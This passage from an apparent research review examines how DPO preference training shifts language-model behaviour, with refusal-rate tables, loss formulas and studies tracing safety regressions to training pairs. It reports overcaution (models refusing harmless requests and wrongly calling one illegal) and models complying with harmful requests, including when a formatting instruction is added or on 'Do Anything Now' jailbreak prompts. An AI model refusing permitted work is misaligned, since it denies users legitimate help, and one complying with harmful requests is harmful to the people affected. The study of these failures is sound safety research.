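After DPO, however, the models refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 3–7% to 14–37%. On OR-Bench, a similar test, it rose from about 2% to 11–45%. In one example, a user asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes. The 12-billion-parameter model refused, wrongly called this illegal, and then repeated the refusal word for word. An AI judge also rated all eight models' answers to ordinary instructions as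 less helpful than before DPO.

Undesirable responses did become more common in these models, but they were mostly unnecessary refusals and poorer answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa link these problems to displacement, with some evidence. Their loss, Suan, penalises any movement of either response's probability away from the reference model. In Gemma-2-9B, it avoided the fall in the probability of preferred responses. Across the eight models, refusals on XSTest stayed between 5% and 10%, and unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench were between 8% and 16%. Suan therefore led to fewer needless refusals than DPO but slightly more harmful answers. It also uses a different preference term, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reducing displacement.

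The results probably differ from those of Razin and colleagues more because of the pairs than because of model size. The Llama models in the two experiments have the same number of parameters and come from neighbouring versions of the same family. Most pairs in Razin and colleagues' experiment consisted of two refusals, while each pair in the other experiment contained a safe answer and an unsafe one. The starting models also differed, and a model that complies with about 40% of unsafe requests has more room to improve through safety training than one that already refuses most of them.

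### Mixed results in Arabic

However, pairing refusals with harmful answers does not guarantee more refusals. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) first used SFT to teach Arabic-capable models to refuse, then ran DPO on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign prompts. For harmful prompts, a refusal was preferred over a harmful answer. For benign prompts, in the version discussed below, a helpful answer was preferred over a refusal. They tested the models on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 benign prompts written by people.

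| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before → after DPO | Benign prompts refused, before → after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% → 89.5% | 18.6% → 13.7% |
| ALLaM-7B | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% |

After DPO, refusal rates on harmful prompts fell in three of the four models, but by only 3 to 7 percentage points. Half of the pairs taught the models to help instead of refusing, which could explain the drop without displacement. The refusal rate also doesn't measure harm directly, because an answer can fail to refuse without being harmful. When people examined a sample of answers, they found 44 responses to harmful prompts that did not count as effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, and the other 19 were partial refusals, confused answers or safe redirections.

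The results also depended heavily on the details of the training run. With another version of the benign pairs, Llama refused 29.5% of benign prompts after one run and 74.8% after another, although only the order of the training file differed. These were single runs, and the software reshuffled the data anyway, so Zbib and colleagues treat the gap as a sign of fragility rather than an effect of the order. A shift of a few points in any one model therefore shouldn't be given much weight.

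### Pairs can be too easy to tell apart

Razin and colleagues conclude that preference data should contain sufficiently distinct responses. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *More is Less* that such data can also cause problems. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts and varied only where the answers came from. In one version, the model wrote several answers and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In another, the preferred answer came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and the dispreferred one from the model in training.

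Wang and colleagues tested safety with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and counted the answers that an AI judge gave the worst of five harm scores. Models trained on their own answers were consistently the safest. Using a stronger model's answers as the preferred ones gave the worst results. With the GPT-4o pairs, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but the models still gave many harmful answers. A simple classifier could easily tell the preferred answers from the dispreferred ones in these pairs, so Wang and colleagues infer that the models learned differences in style instead of what makes an answer safe.

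This seems to conflict with the experiment of Razin and colleagues, in which training on a model's own answers caused the damage and training on other models' answers did not. Differences in how the two groups built their pairs may explain most of the conflict. Wang and colleagues paired the best and worst of several answers, which gives a wider gap in safety than pairing two samples that are usually both refusals. In the gold pairs, a varied set of models wrote both the refusals and the compliant answers, so a particular model's style was a less reliable clue to which answer was preferred. No experiment described here tested this explanation directly.

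Some training recipes already remove pairs whose answers are too close in safety. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling several answers per prompt for a set of Japanese models and having a judge model score their safety from 1 to 5. The developers kept a safety pair only if the best answer scored above 3 and the worst scored at least one point lower. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) also recommends a minimum gap, on the grounds that pairs that differ only slightly in safety give a weak or misleading signal. Filters like these would remove many of the two-refusal pairs that caused the harm in the SORRY-Bench experiment. But they use a judge's scores, not the model's representations of the answers, so two similar refusals with scores of 5 and 4 would still pass the LLM-jp filter.

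### A near-perfect margin and no change in behaviour

Even without displacement, DPO can fail to make a model refuse harmful requests. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe three failed attempts to use DPO to correct versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model that complied with nearly all such requests.

The most informative attempt was on the first generation of the model. In each training pair, the preferred response was a good refusal and the rejected one was a harmful answer the model had given. A first round of 24 steps, with β at 0.1, had almost no effect. After a second round of 153 steps at the same β and twice the learning rate, the training metrics looked excellent, with a margin of 1.03 and a higher implicit reward for the preferred response in almost every pair. But the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, and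 its answers to training prompts had not changed.

The preferred responses had an average implicit reward of +0.85. Dividing by β gives a rise of 8.5 in log probability, which makes a typical refusal about 4,900 times as likely. The harmful answers had become about one sixth as likely. But a refusal that started with a probability of one in a billion would still occur only about five times in a million. Menezes and colleagues explain the failure similarly, noting that the margin compares two fixed texts, while the model's behaviour depends on the first token it generates when writing freely, and this model had a strong tendency to start complying.

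With only 16 prompts, a model that refused as many as 17% of such requests could still refuse none by chance. But the other two attempts also failed, including one that trained the second-generation model on about 28,400 pairs from another group. Supervised training on refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data, then raised that model's refusal rate on 218 held-out prompts from at most about 3% to 97.2%. The model could therefore learn to refuse, but neither a wide margin nor a rise in the preferred responses' likelihood had been enough to make it do so.

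## What developers of models with 70 to 405 billion parameters reported

Almost all the experiments described so far used models with at most 12 billion parameters. The evidence on larger models comes mainly from developers, who used DPO as one step in building a model and wrote about it only briefly. Two teams working on models with 70 and 340 billion parameters saw the likelihood of preferred responses fall, and Meta took precautions against this in models with up to 405 billion. None of these accounts describes a model that switched to answers of the opposite meaning, though the output of one 70-billion-parameter model degenerated into counting and repetition. It is hard to tell whether large models avoided worse failures because displacement does them little harm or because their developers prevented it.

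### A measured fall at 70 billion parameters

The most complete measurements are in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, by a team from Meta and New York University that trained Llama-2-70B-Chat to reason step by step. For GSM8K (school mathematics problems), the model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. The team formed 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, each with one solution that reached the right answer and one that didn't. It then compared plain DPO, at a β of 0.1, with DPO plus an SFT term. It did the same for ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems).

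The table shows the percentage of test problems that each version solved after one round of training.

| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO after that SFT | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |

On GSM8K, the log probability of the preferred solutions fell during plain DPO, but the share of problems the model solved rose by six percentage points. The plain DPO loss has no term to keep the probability of preferred solutions from falling. A correct solution can take many forms, so a good part of the lost probability probably went to other correct solutions.

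The run that began with SFT looks worse, because DPO lowered accuracy from the 65.2% reached with SFT alone to 60.3%. The preferred solutions also lost more log probability in this run than in the one without SFT, as one would expect if displacement caused the drop. But the other two datasets don't fit that explanation. In the plain DPO runs that the team plotted for ARC-Challenge and MATH, the log probability of the preferred solutions rose slightly. DPO after SFT raised accuracy by 3.7 points on ARC-Challenge and lowered it by 6.3 on MATH. Across the three datasets, the direction in which the preferred solutions' log probability moved was a poor guide to whether the model improved.

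With the SFT term, the preferred solutions became more likely on all three datasets and accuracy was highest. Three more rounds of training raised accuracy on GSM8K to 81.6%. The team considered the term crucial, but the term also trains the model directly on correct solutions, so the gain may not have come from preventing a drop in their likelihood. The team was also unsure whether the term would be necessary for responses written by other models.

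### NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) contains the observation from the largest model. During DPO, the likelihoods of both preferred and dispreferred responses dropped consistently while the gap between them grew, "even if chosen responses are high-quality". NVIDIA reported this in a sentence and did not publish a curve, so the size of the drop is unknown. NVIDIA also trained several intermediate models and did not specify which of them showed the drop.

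There was also some mild harm. When training ran long enough, the model tended to overfit, and a gain on one test usually came with a loss on another. NVIDIA gives the example of a higher score on MT-Bench, where an AI judge rates conversations, and a lower score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. NVIDIA did not show that the falling likelihoods caused this trade-off.

NVIDIA's settings may have made a fall in likelihood more likely. It tried values of β between 0.0003 and 0.003, far below the usual 0.1. The DPO push on a pair of responses, β × σ(−margin), weakens only as the margin grows, and about half of the initial push remains at a margin of 1. To reach that margin, the log ratio between the two responses has to change by 10 when β is 0.1, but by 1,000 when β is 0.001. In practice the push hardly weakens, and a low learning rate (at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ here) and a single pass over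 the data keep the model near its starting point.

The developers responded by adding an SFT term on the preferred responses. They thought this especially useful because their preference data did not come from the reference model. When they could not check an answer directly, they used a reward model to keep only pairs with a good preferred response, so that the model would not learn mediocre answers. That left 160,000 examples.

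They then continued with a new loss, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO). Let $a$ be the margin and $b$ the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives the two responses, and write $q = \sigma(a)$ and $p = \sigma(b)$. The loss is

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is lowest when $a = b$. DPO always rewards a wider margin, whereas RPO pushes back once the margin exceeds the difference in quality. NVIDIA's reason was that some dispreferred responses are only slightly worse than the preferred ones, and DPO makes a model unlearn them needlessly. But RPO also depends only on the margin so, as with DPO, the loss can be the same whether the preferred response has gained probability or lost most of it. The new loss limits how long the push lasts, and any direct protection for the preferred response comes from the SFT term, which NVIDIA kept at a smaller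 weight.

| | After SFT | After DPO with SFT term | After one round of RPO | After three rounds of RPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 |

The DPO stage with safeguards changed scores little in either direction, and most of the improvement came afterwards. Because these scores come from the recipe with safeguards, they can't be used to estimate how much damage the original recipe would have done.

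### Precautions in Smaug-72B and Llama 3

Pal and colleagues, who had described the fall in preferred responses' likelihood in early 2024, modified the loss for their model Smaug-72B to guard against it. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the change as an extra factor meant to keep log-likelihoods high when the two responses differ by only a few edits. Smaug-72B is evidence that developers of a large model took the problem seriously, but like the Nemotron scores, it can't show what plain DPO would have done to the same model.

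Meta did something similar for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. It ran six rounds of post-training, each with new preference data and a DPO stage with β set to 0.1. It added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss, both to preserve the desired format of answers and to keep the log probability of preferred responses from falling. For the second purpose, Meta cited the work on Smaug and on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Meta's description of the DPO stage gives no log probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the term prevented the fall in the 405-billion-parameter model.

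Meta did see one kind of bad behaviour, which it linked to the form of the DPO loss. Every response contains formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends it. When these counted towards the loss, the model could repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta hypothesised that this happened because the loss pushes the probability of shared tokens up in the preferred response and down in the rejected one. It therefore left the formatting tokens out of the loss. The problem is related to displacement because it comes from what the two responses share, but it affected the form of the answers rather than their meaning.

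Two other choices should also have reduced displacement, though Meta may not have made them for that reason. Meta trained only on pairs in which raters found one response "better" or "significantly better". It discarded pairs of similar quality, many of which were probably the near-identical pairs that Razin and colleagues link to displacement. It also used mainly recent data from its best models at the time, so dispreferred responses were less likely to be the improbable texts that cause strong squeezing.

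### How much a small SFT term can do

A weight of 0.2 may sound like solid protection, but its effect depends on a detail of the loss. The Llama 2 team divided the SFT term by the length of the response. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, where $d_w$ is the weight of the push on the preferred response and $d_l$ that on the dispreferred one, such a term changes the ratio from 1 to

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{L\,\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})},$$

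where α is the weight of the term and $L$ is the number of tokens in the preferred response. For the Llama 2 runs, α was 1 and β was 0.1. A solution of 200 tokens would have a ratio of 1.1 at the start, 1.4 at a margin of 2 and 3.8 at a margin of 4. The term is a weak brake at first and gets relatively stronger as the DPO push fades.

Responses in Meta's preference data averaged 284 tokens. If Meta also divided by length, the ratio for a typical Llama 3 pair would be 1.01 at the start and 1.06 at a margin of 2. In the earlier example with overlapping gradients, the preferred response lost likelihood whenever the ratio was below 1.2, so a term this weak would not have stopped the fall early on. If Meta did not divide by length, the ratio would start at 5, which is more than enough to stop it. Meta described its term as similar to the one in the Llama 2 work, which suggests that it did divide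 by length. Preferred responses may therefore have lost likelihood in Llama 3 despite the precaution.

### A 70-billion-parameter model that collapsed

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report a more dramatic failure in an appendix to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which tested whether models can learn the values of different groups of people. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B with SFT and then DPO to favour one of four kinds of values: traditional, secular-rational, survival or self-expression. A β of 0.05 worked for every combination of model and values except the 70-billion-parameter model with self-expression values. That model began to write counting sequences (1, 2, 3 and so on) or repeat itself at the end of its answers. Raising β to 0.2 solved the problem, and the model still learned. When it was trained on the most varied data, a judge model preferred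 its answers to the original model's 87% of the time on the target value.

This account includes no log probabilities, so displacement is a possible cause but not an established one. A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference model in every respect, not only in the probability it gives to preferred responses. The learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is another possible cause, since it was twice the rate Meta used for Llama 3. The model's failure to end its responses also resembles the repetition that Meta traced to formatting tokens. If the token that ends a response had lost probability, the model would have kept writing, but Zhang and colleagues did not report testing this.

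Other runs have also depended on β. *Antislop* (2025) used DPO to stop Gemma 3 12B from overusing 1,000 words and phrases. Its writing quality fell by less than 1% at a β of 1, but fell markedly at 0.3 and below. A low β can also cause problems outside DPO. When Zhang and colleagues used the reinforcement learning method GRPO with too low a β, some models ended up answering "no" to almost every statement.

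*ECHO* (2026) reports the kind of measurement needed to explain such a collapse. It trained Llama-2-7B with a loss related to DPO's that ranks four responses at a time instead of comparing two. On new examples the model picked the best response 99.5% of the time. Within 504 steps, however, 89% of the probability that other tokens had lost was now on one meaningless token, "textt", and almost every answer turned into repetitions of it. Fourteen of 17 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, collapsed when trained for up to six times as long. The original model had given "textt" an extremely low probability, so the squeezing effect, which favours the most likely answers, doesn't explain this. The result shows that a model can rank responses almost perfectly while generating useless ones. It is unknown whether anything similar happened in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

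### Large models that still have a DPO stage

DPO is no longer central to training the most capable models. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) includes it as one option for preference training, but the recent recipes he describes rely mainly on reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a model learns from several specialised teacher models. He also cites an estimate that reinforcement learning and other post-training grew from 5% to 55% of Anthropic and OpenAI's computing power between early 2024 and late 2026. Displacement under DPO may therefore matter less for the newest frontier models than it did for those of 2024.

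Some developers still use DPO, though. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give three reasons: it costs less than methods that generate new responses during training, it works for tasks without checkable answers, and it prepares a model well for later reinforcement learning. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) applies it to specialist formal-reasoning models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the largest model, DPO raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points over SFT.

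The largest openly documented case is Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in sizes up to 405 billion parameters. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a length-normalised form of DPO, which divides each response's implicit reward by its number of tokens before comparing them. If $R^+$ and $R^-$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses, the loss on a pair is

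$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{R^+}{|y^+|} - \frac{R^-}{|y^-|}\Big).$$

The developers set β to 5, but the loss divides by response length, so this amounts to 0.02 for a response of 250 tokens. Dividing by length also makes the ratio $d_w/d_l$ equal to $|y^-|/|y^+|$. If the dispreferred response is twice as long as the preferred one, the push on the preferred response is twice as strong as the push on the dispreferred one. This should counteract the extra drag from long dispreferred responses, but it worsens displacement when the preferred response is longer. The developers chose this loss for its benchmark scores, not for its effect on displacement.

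In the developers' early trials, scores depended heavily on the training settings. The starting model averaged 55.7. Plain DPO lowered this to 55.2, while the best length-normalised run, with one pass over the data, raised it to 57.3. A run with three passes and otherwise identical settings scored 53.4, and a three-pass run with β lowered to 2 scored 46.8. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the developers used one pass and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, and described their approach to large models as a "lighter touch". Their listed settings for that run include no weight for an SFT term.

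Olmo 3, from the same institute, has only 7 and 32 billion parameters, but the way its developers built their preference pairs is relevant. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the preferred responses for the reasoning models came from Qwen3-32B and the dispreferred ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one fiftieth of the size. This method, called delta learning, is based on the idea that a clear difference in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either.

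A test on a 7-billion-parameter development version supports this. Further SFT on the preferred responses lowered the model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, with losses on every benchmark. DPO on the pairs instead raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. The developers suspect that the preferred responses were weaker than data the model had already learned from. If so, a developer should not want to make those responses more likely, and a fall in their likelihood would be no cause for concern. The developers still found early stopping important, and they chose how much data to use by comparing benchmark scores.

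These pairs may have drawbacks. In tests on smaller models, Curci and colleagues found that pairs from two fixed models consistently gave worse results than pairs from many models. OLMo-2-1B's average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.14 points with the fixed pairs and rose by 4.80 points with the original, more varied data. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to recognise the stronger generator's style.

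Any developer who runs DPO could report on displacement with almost no extra work, since the loss requires the log probabilities of both responses at every step. The Tülu 3 developers computed the starting model's log probabilities for the whole dataset in advance, to save memory. But the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 developers chose their settings by benchmark scores, which can be excellent whether the preferred responses have become more or less likely.

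### Mostly benign, or prevented?

The DPO stage raised the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3's score from 78.1 to 80.5 on the developers' main set of skills, and from 41.0 to 44.4 on tests they had held back. The 405-billion-parameter version did so well on GSM8K after SFT and DPO that the developers dropped that dataset from the next stage. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), on the earlier Tülu 2, reported that DPO scaled to 70 billion parameters "without issues", though the models lost ability in languages other than English and wrote longer answers.

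Displacement at this size may be mostly benign. The best evidence is the GSM8K run on Llama 2, where the model improved despite a measured fall in the likelihood of preferred responses and a loss with no term to prevent it. Tülu 3 adds some support because its 405-billion-parameter model performed well without a listed SFT term, but the benchmark scores don't show how far the likelihood of its preferred responses fell, or whether it fell at all.

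The other reading is that developers prevented the harm. NVIDIA, Meta and the Smaug team all changed the loss, and most large runs also used a low learning rate, a single pass over the data or both. Public results are also strongly selected, because developers compare many runs and release the best, so a model ruined by displacement would never reach the public. The 70-billion-parameter collapse is known only because Zhang and colleagues explained an unusual setting. Changing the loss can also make a very large difference in smaller models. *GroupDPO* (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with a variant of DPO that uses several responses per prompt. Without an SFT term, the model's average score on six mathematics tests was 38.2% after 200 steps and zero after 1,139. With the term and the same β, it was 46.5% at the end.

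Neither reading explains all the large-model evidence, but the benign one fits somewhat better if "benign" means that the model does not become worse than it was before. Where developers reported results from plain DPO on large models, the usual drawback was a smaller gain or a trade-off between skills. The losses after SFT on GSM8K and MATH are exceptions, and the MATH loss came without a reported fall in the probability of the preferred solutions. The precautions matter more for long runs, low values of β and high learning rates, where models of all sizes have broken down. This comparison rests on very few runs, and only the Llama 2 team published both the log probabilities and the accuracy of a large model trained without the precautions.

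Average scores can also hide damage in a narrow area. The skills of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 improved at the DPO stage, but its overall safety score fell from 94.4 to 89.0. It still refused 97.8% of plainly harmful requests on one standard test, down from 98.8%. But its score on "Do Anything Now" prompts, which try to talk a model out of its rules, fell from 93.7 to 69.0. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone whether displaced refusals, the content of the preference data or something else was responsible.

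## Safety regressions traced in released models

Tülu 3 70B's loss of safety can be investigated further because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes its preference pairs and its checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved between training stages. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, used this material in two studies to trace losses of safety to training pairs. Both studies point mainly to pairs whose preferred response complied with a harmful request. If that is right, the models learned the behaviour their training rewarded, which is a different mechanism from displacement. But the researchers evaluated the models' answers and did not measure the log probabilities of the training responses, so displacement could still be part of the cause.

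### A formatting instruction that changes the answer

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO. When a harmful request came with an unrelated formatting instruction, such as a word limit, the SFT model refused but the DPO model often complied. Without the extra instruction, both refused. On one request, the DPO model complied in 95 of 100 attempts with the word limit and in none without it.

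To measure this, they took 120 such prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, sampled 100 answers to each, and had GPT-5-mini judge them. The share of harmful answers rose sharply from the SFT model to the DPO model, and the increase was even larger in OLMo 2 32B. The 120 prompts share a narrow format, but the 7B model also gave harmful answers more often after DPO on a separate set with more natural wording. The increase therefore extended to prompts outside the training set, though only to prompts of a particular kind.

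### Matching a change in behaviour to training pairs

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri compared activations, the vectors that a layer of the network computes for each token. Let $a(x,y)$ be the average activation over a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, always computed with the SFT model. For a prompt that the two models answer differently, the change in behaviour is the vector

$$b = a(x,\,y_{\text{DPO}}) - a(x,\,y_{\text{SFT}}),$$

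where $y_{\text{DPO}}$ and $y_{\text{SFT}}$ are the two models' answers. A training pair with prompt $\tilde{x}$ gets a similar vector,

$$d = a(\tilde{x},\,y^+) - a(\tilde{x},\,y^-).$$

The pair's score is then the cosine similarity between $b$ and $d$. A high score means that the preferred response differs from the dispreferred one in much the same way as the DPO model's answer differs from the SFT model's.

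The researchers started with 8,000 harmful requests written by another model, Grok 4. They kept the 150 that drew a harmful answer only from the DPO model, and only when a formatting instruction was added. They averaged the vectors for these 150 requests to make the probe. To check the probe, they added it to the SFT model's activations while the model was answering. The SFT model began to comply with harmful requests, but again only when these came with a formatting instruction.

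Xiao and Aranguri then ranked the 378,000 pairs that Ai2 had used for DPO. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or sexually explicit request and the dispreferred response refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs it was the other way round.

Such pairs probably got into the data because of how Ai2 built it. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the preferred response, and another chosen at random became the dispreferred one. A grader that rewards following instructions can easily rate a compliant answer above a refusal.

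Displacement could also produce a high score, so the score alone does not identify the mechanism. A pair that prefers a mild refusal to a firm one could point towards compliance, just as No minus Never can point towards Yes in the theory of Razin and colleagues. The evidence for bad data is what the top pairs contain and what happened when Xiao and Aranguri changed them.

### Retraining on edited data

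They repeated the DPO stage from the SFT checkpoint with three kinds of change to the data. The last column compares each result with a run on the original data.

| Change to the data | Pairs affected | Fall in harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the top-ranked pairs | 30,000 (8%) | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and dispreferred responses in those pairs | 30,000 (8%) | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four models | perhaps 37% | 84% |

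Swapping is the most informative of the three because it changes only the labels. The texts, the amount of training and the similarity between the two responses in each pair stay the same. Swapping had a larger effect than removing the pairs, as one would expect if the model was learning from the labels. However, the swapped pairs also train the model directly to refuse, which could offset compliance that had another cause, including displacement. Removal avoids this problem, and it still cut harmful answers by 63%.

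The 84% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Xiao and Aranguri used four ranking methods to choose which models to drop. Each method chose a different set of four, and the figure comes from the most effective set. Dropping these models probably also removed far more data than the other changes did. If all 20 models had supplied responses equally often, about 37% of pairs would have contained at least one response from the four.

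Swapping pairs slightly lowered the GSM8K score, and both swapping and removing pairs made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often. None of the edits fully eliminated the behaviour. The remaining harmful answers could come from similar pairs further down the ranking, from behaviour already present in the SFT model, or from displacement.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

In the second study, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of DPO before running it. Their main dataset was Dolci, which was used to train Ai2's Olmo 3 models and includes about 260,000 preference pairs. They first ran SFT on Llama-3.1-8B with the Dolci examples. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as combinations of a few of about 65,000 features. Many features respond to a recognisable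 concept, such as a refusal or a religious topic.

Features that tend to be active together formed 814 clusters. For a training pair $i$ and a cluster $R_m$ with $|R_m|$ features, Bhalla and colleagues computed

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m}\Big(\mathbb{1}[c_{i,g}>0.01]-\mathbb{1}[r_{i,g}>0.01]\Big),$$

where $c_{i,g}$ is the share of tokens in the preferred response on which feature $g$ is active, and $r_{i,g}$ is the same share for the dispreferred response. If a cluster has four features, of which three are active only in the preferred response and one only in the dispreferred response, then $u$ is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

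They also grouped the pairs by the concepts that appeared in either response, ignoring which response was preferred. For each group, they compared the average $u$ inside and outside the group. A positive difference for a feature predicts that DPO will strengthen it on that kind of material. Comparing with the rest of the data removes general effects, such as preferred responses being longer.

After DPO, the researchers sampled answers to Dolci prompts from the SFT and DPO models and measured how the features had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes ($R^2$ = 0.9). A second version of the method, which looks for effects on narrow types of prompt, accounted for 58%. Many of those prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data.

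The 90% figure is fairly good evidence that catastrophic displacement was not the main effect of DPO here. If DPO had mostly moved probability to answers unlike either response in a pair, features absent from both responses would have become more common, even though the method predicts little change for them. But the figure describes broad averages on prompts from the training data, in which formatting and tone are prominent, so a rare harmful behaviour would hardly affect it. Nor would benign displacement, since a reworded answer has much the same features as the original.

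### Harmful answers in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters

One prediction was that DPO on Dolci would weaken refusals, because many pairs rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, these requests often used a fictional setting as justification. The preferred response went along with the fiction, while the dispreferred one refused.

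Bhalla and colleagues tested the prediction on four models, training three on the Dolci pairs and the fourth, Tülu 3 70B, on its own set of 337,000 pairs. They ran the DPO stage themselves, once on all the pairs and once without the 5% that most strongly favoured compliance over refusal. To find that 5%, they took the direction in the SFT model's activations that separates harmful prompts from benign ones and scored each response by how far its activations extended along that direction. They dropped the pairs in which the dispreferred response outscored the preferred one by the most.

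| Model | Harmful answers after SFT | After DPO | After DPO without the 5% | Benign requests answered, SFT → DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 88.8% → 98.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 89.6% → 98.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 90.0% → 100% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 88.4% → 97.6% |

DPO on all the preference pairs made every model give more harmful answers. A combined safety score fell by 4 to 14 percentage points, while average accuracy on 17 reasoning and knowledge tests rose by 3 to 12 points. The models also answered more benign requests, so they became more willing to comply in general.

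The largest model had the largest rise in harmful answers, but it was trained on different data. Among the three models trained on Dolci, the rises were 6.0 points at 8 billion parameters, 1.2 at 7 billion and 5.3 at 32 billion. Safety fell more in the larger Olmo 3 model, as it did in OLMo 2. Size may therefore matter, though the same pattern would appear if larger models learned more from the same bad pairs during DPO.

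### Why the filter points to the data

Without the 5%, DPO left Llama-3.1-8B about as safe as it was after SFT and made the other three models safer. Accuracy stayed within about one point of the ordinary DPO result.

Razin and colleagues blame displacement on pairs with similar responses, such as two refusals. The filter of Bhalla and colleagues kept those pairs and removed pairs with very different responses, yet it repaired the damage. This is strong evidence against displacement as the main cause, because the filter should not have repaired the damage if pairs with similar responses had caused most of it.

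A second remedy, which they call reward shaping, supports the same conclusion. It keeps all the pairs but adds a fixed number to each margin, so that the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\text{margin} + \lambda\,(s^+ - s^-)\big),$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the standardised refusal scores of the preferred and dispreferred responses and λ is negative. The strength of the push at the start of training is proportional to $\sigma(-\lambda(s^+-s^-))$, which is 0.5 in ordinary DPO. With λ at −2, it falls to 0.018 for a pair that prefers compliance by a score gap of 2, and rises to 0.982 for a pair that prefers refusal by the same gap. For two similar refusals, it hardly changes.

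With the best settings, reward shaping cut harmful answers to between 0.3% and 4.0%. It did so without changing the balance between the upward and downward pushes within any preference pair, which determines whether the preferred response loses probability. But the share of benign requests the models answered also fell, to as low as 80.4% for Olmo 3 7B.

These results have some gaps. Bhalla and colleagues list no run that dropped a random 5% of pairs. They reported the best of several settings for the two smallest models, but used only one filter setting each for the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models. The filtered data still contained pairs that favoured refusal over compliance, which train a model to refuse and so could have hidden some harm from displacement. In its own article on the research, Ai2 (2026) says only that Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to pairs that favoured compliance.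 Both studies come from one company, and Aranguri worked on both, so no independent group has confirmed the explanation.

### Pairs that rewarded refusal

Some of the evidence from OLMo 2 is harder to explain by bad data alone. Xiao and Aranguri also compared random test prompts with random training pairs, without choosing a behaviour in advance, and grouped those with similar patterns of cosines. Two clusters contained harmful prompts that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. In one cluster, the training pairs rewarded compliance, as expected. In the other, the preferred response refused and the dispreferred response complied, so training on these pairs should have strengthened refusals, but the model moved towards compliance on the matching prompts.

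A simpler explanation for this apparent displacement is that some pairs rewarded refusal, others rewarded compliance, and those rewarding compliance had more influence. The SFT model already refused these requests, so training it to comply could change its behaviour much more than further training to refuse.

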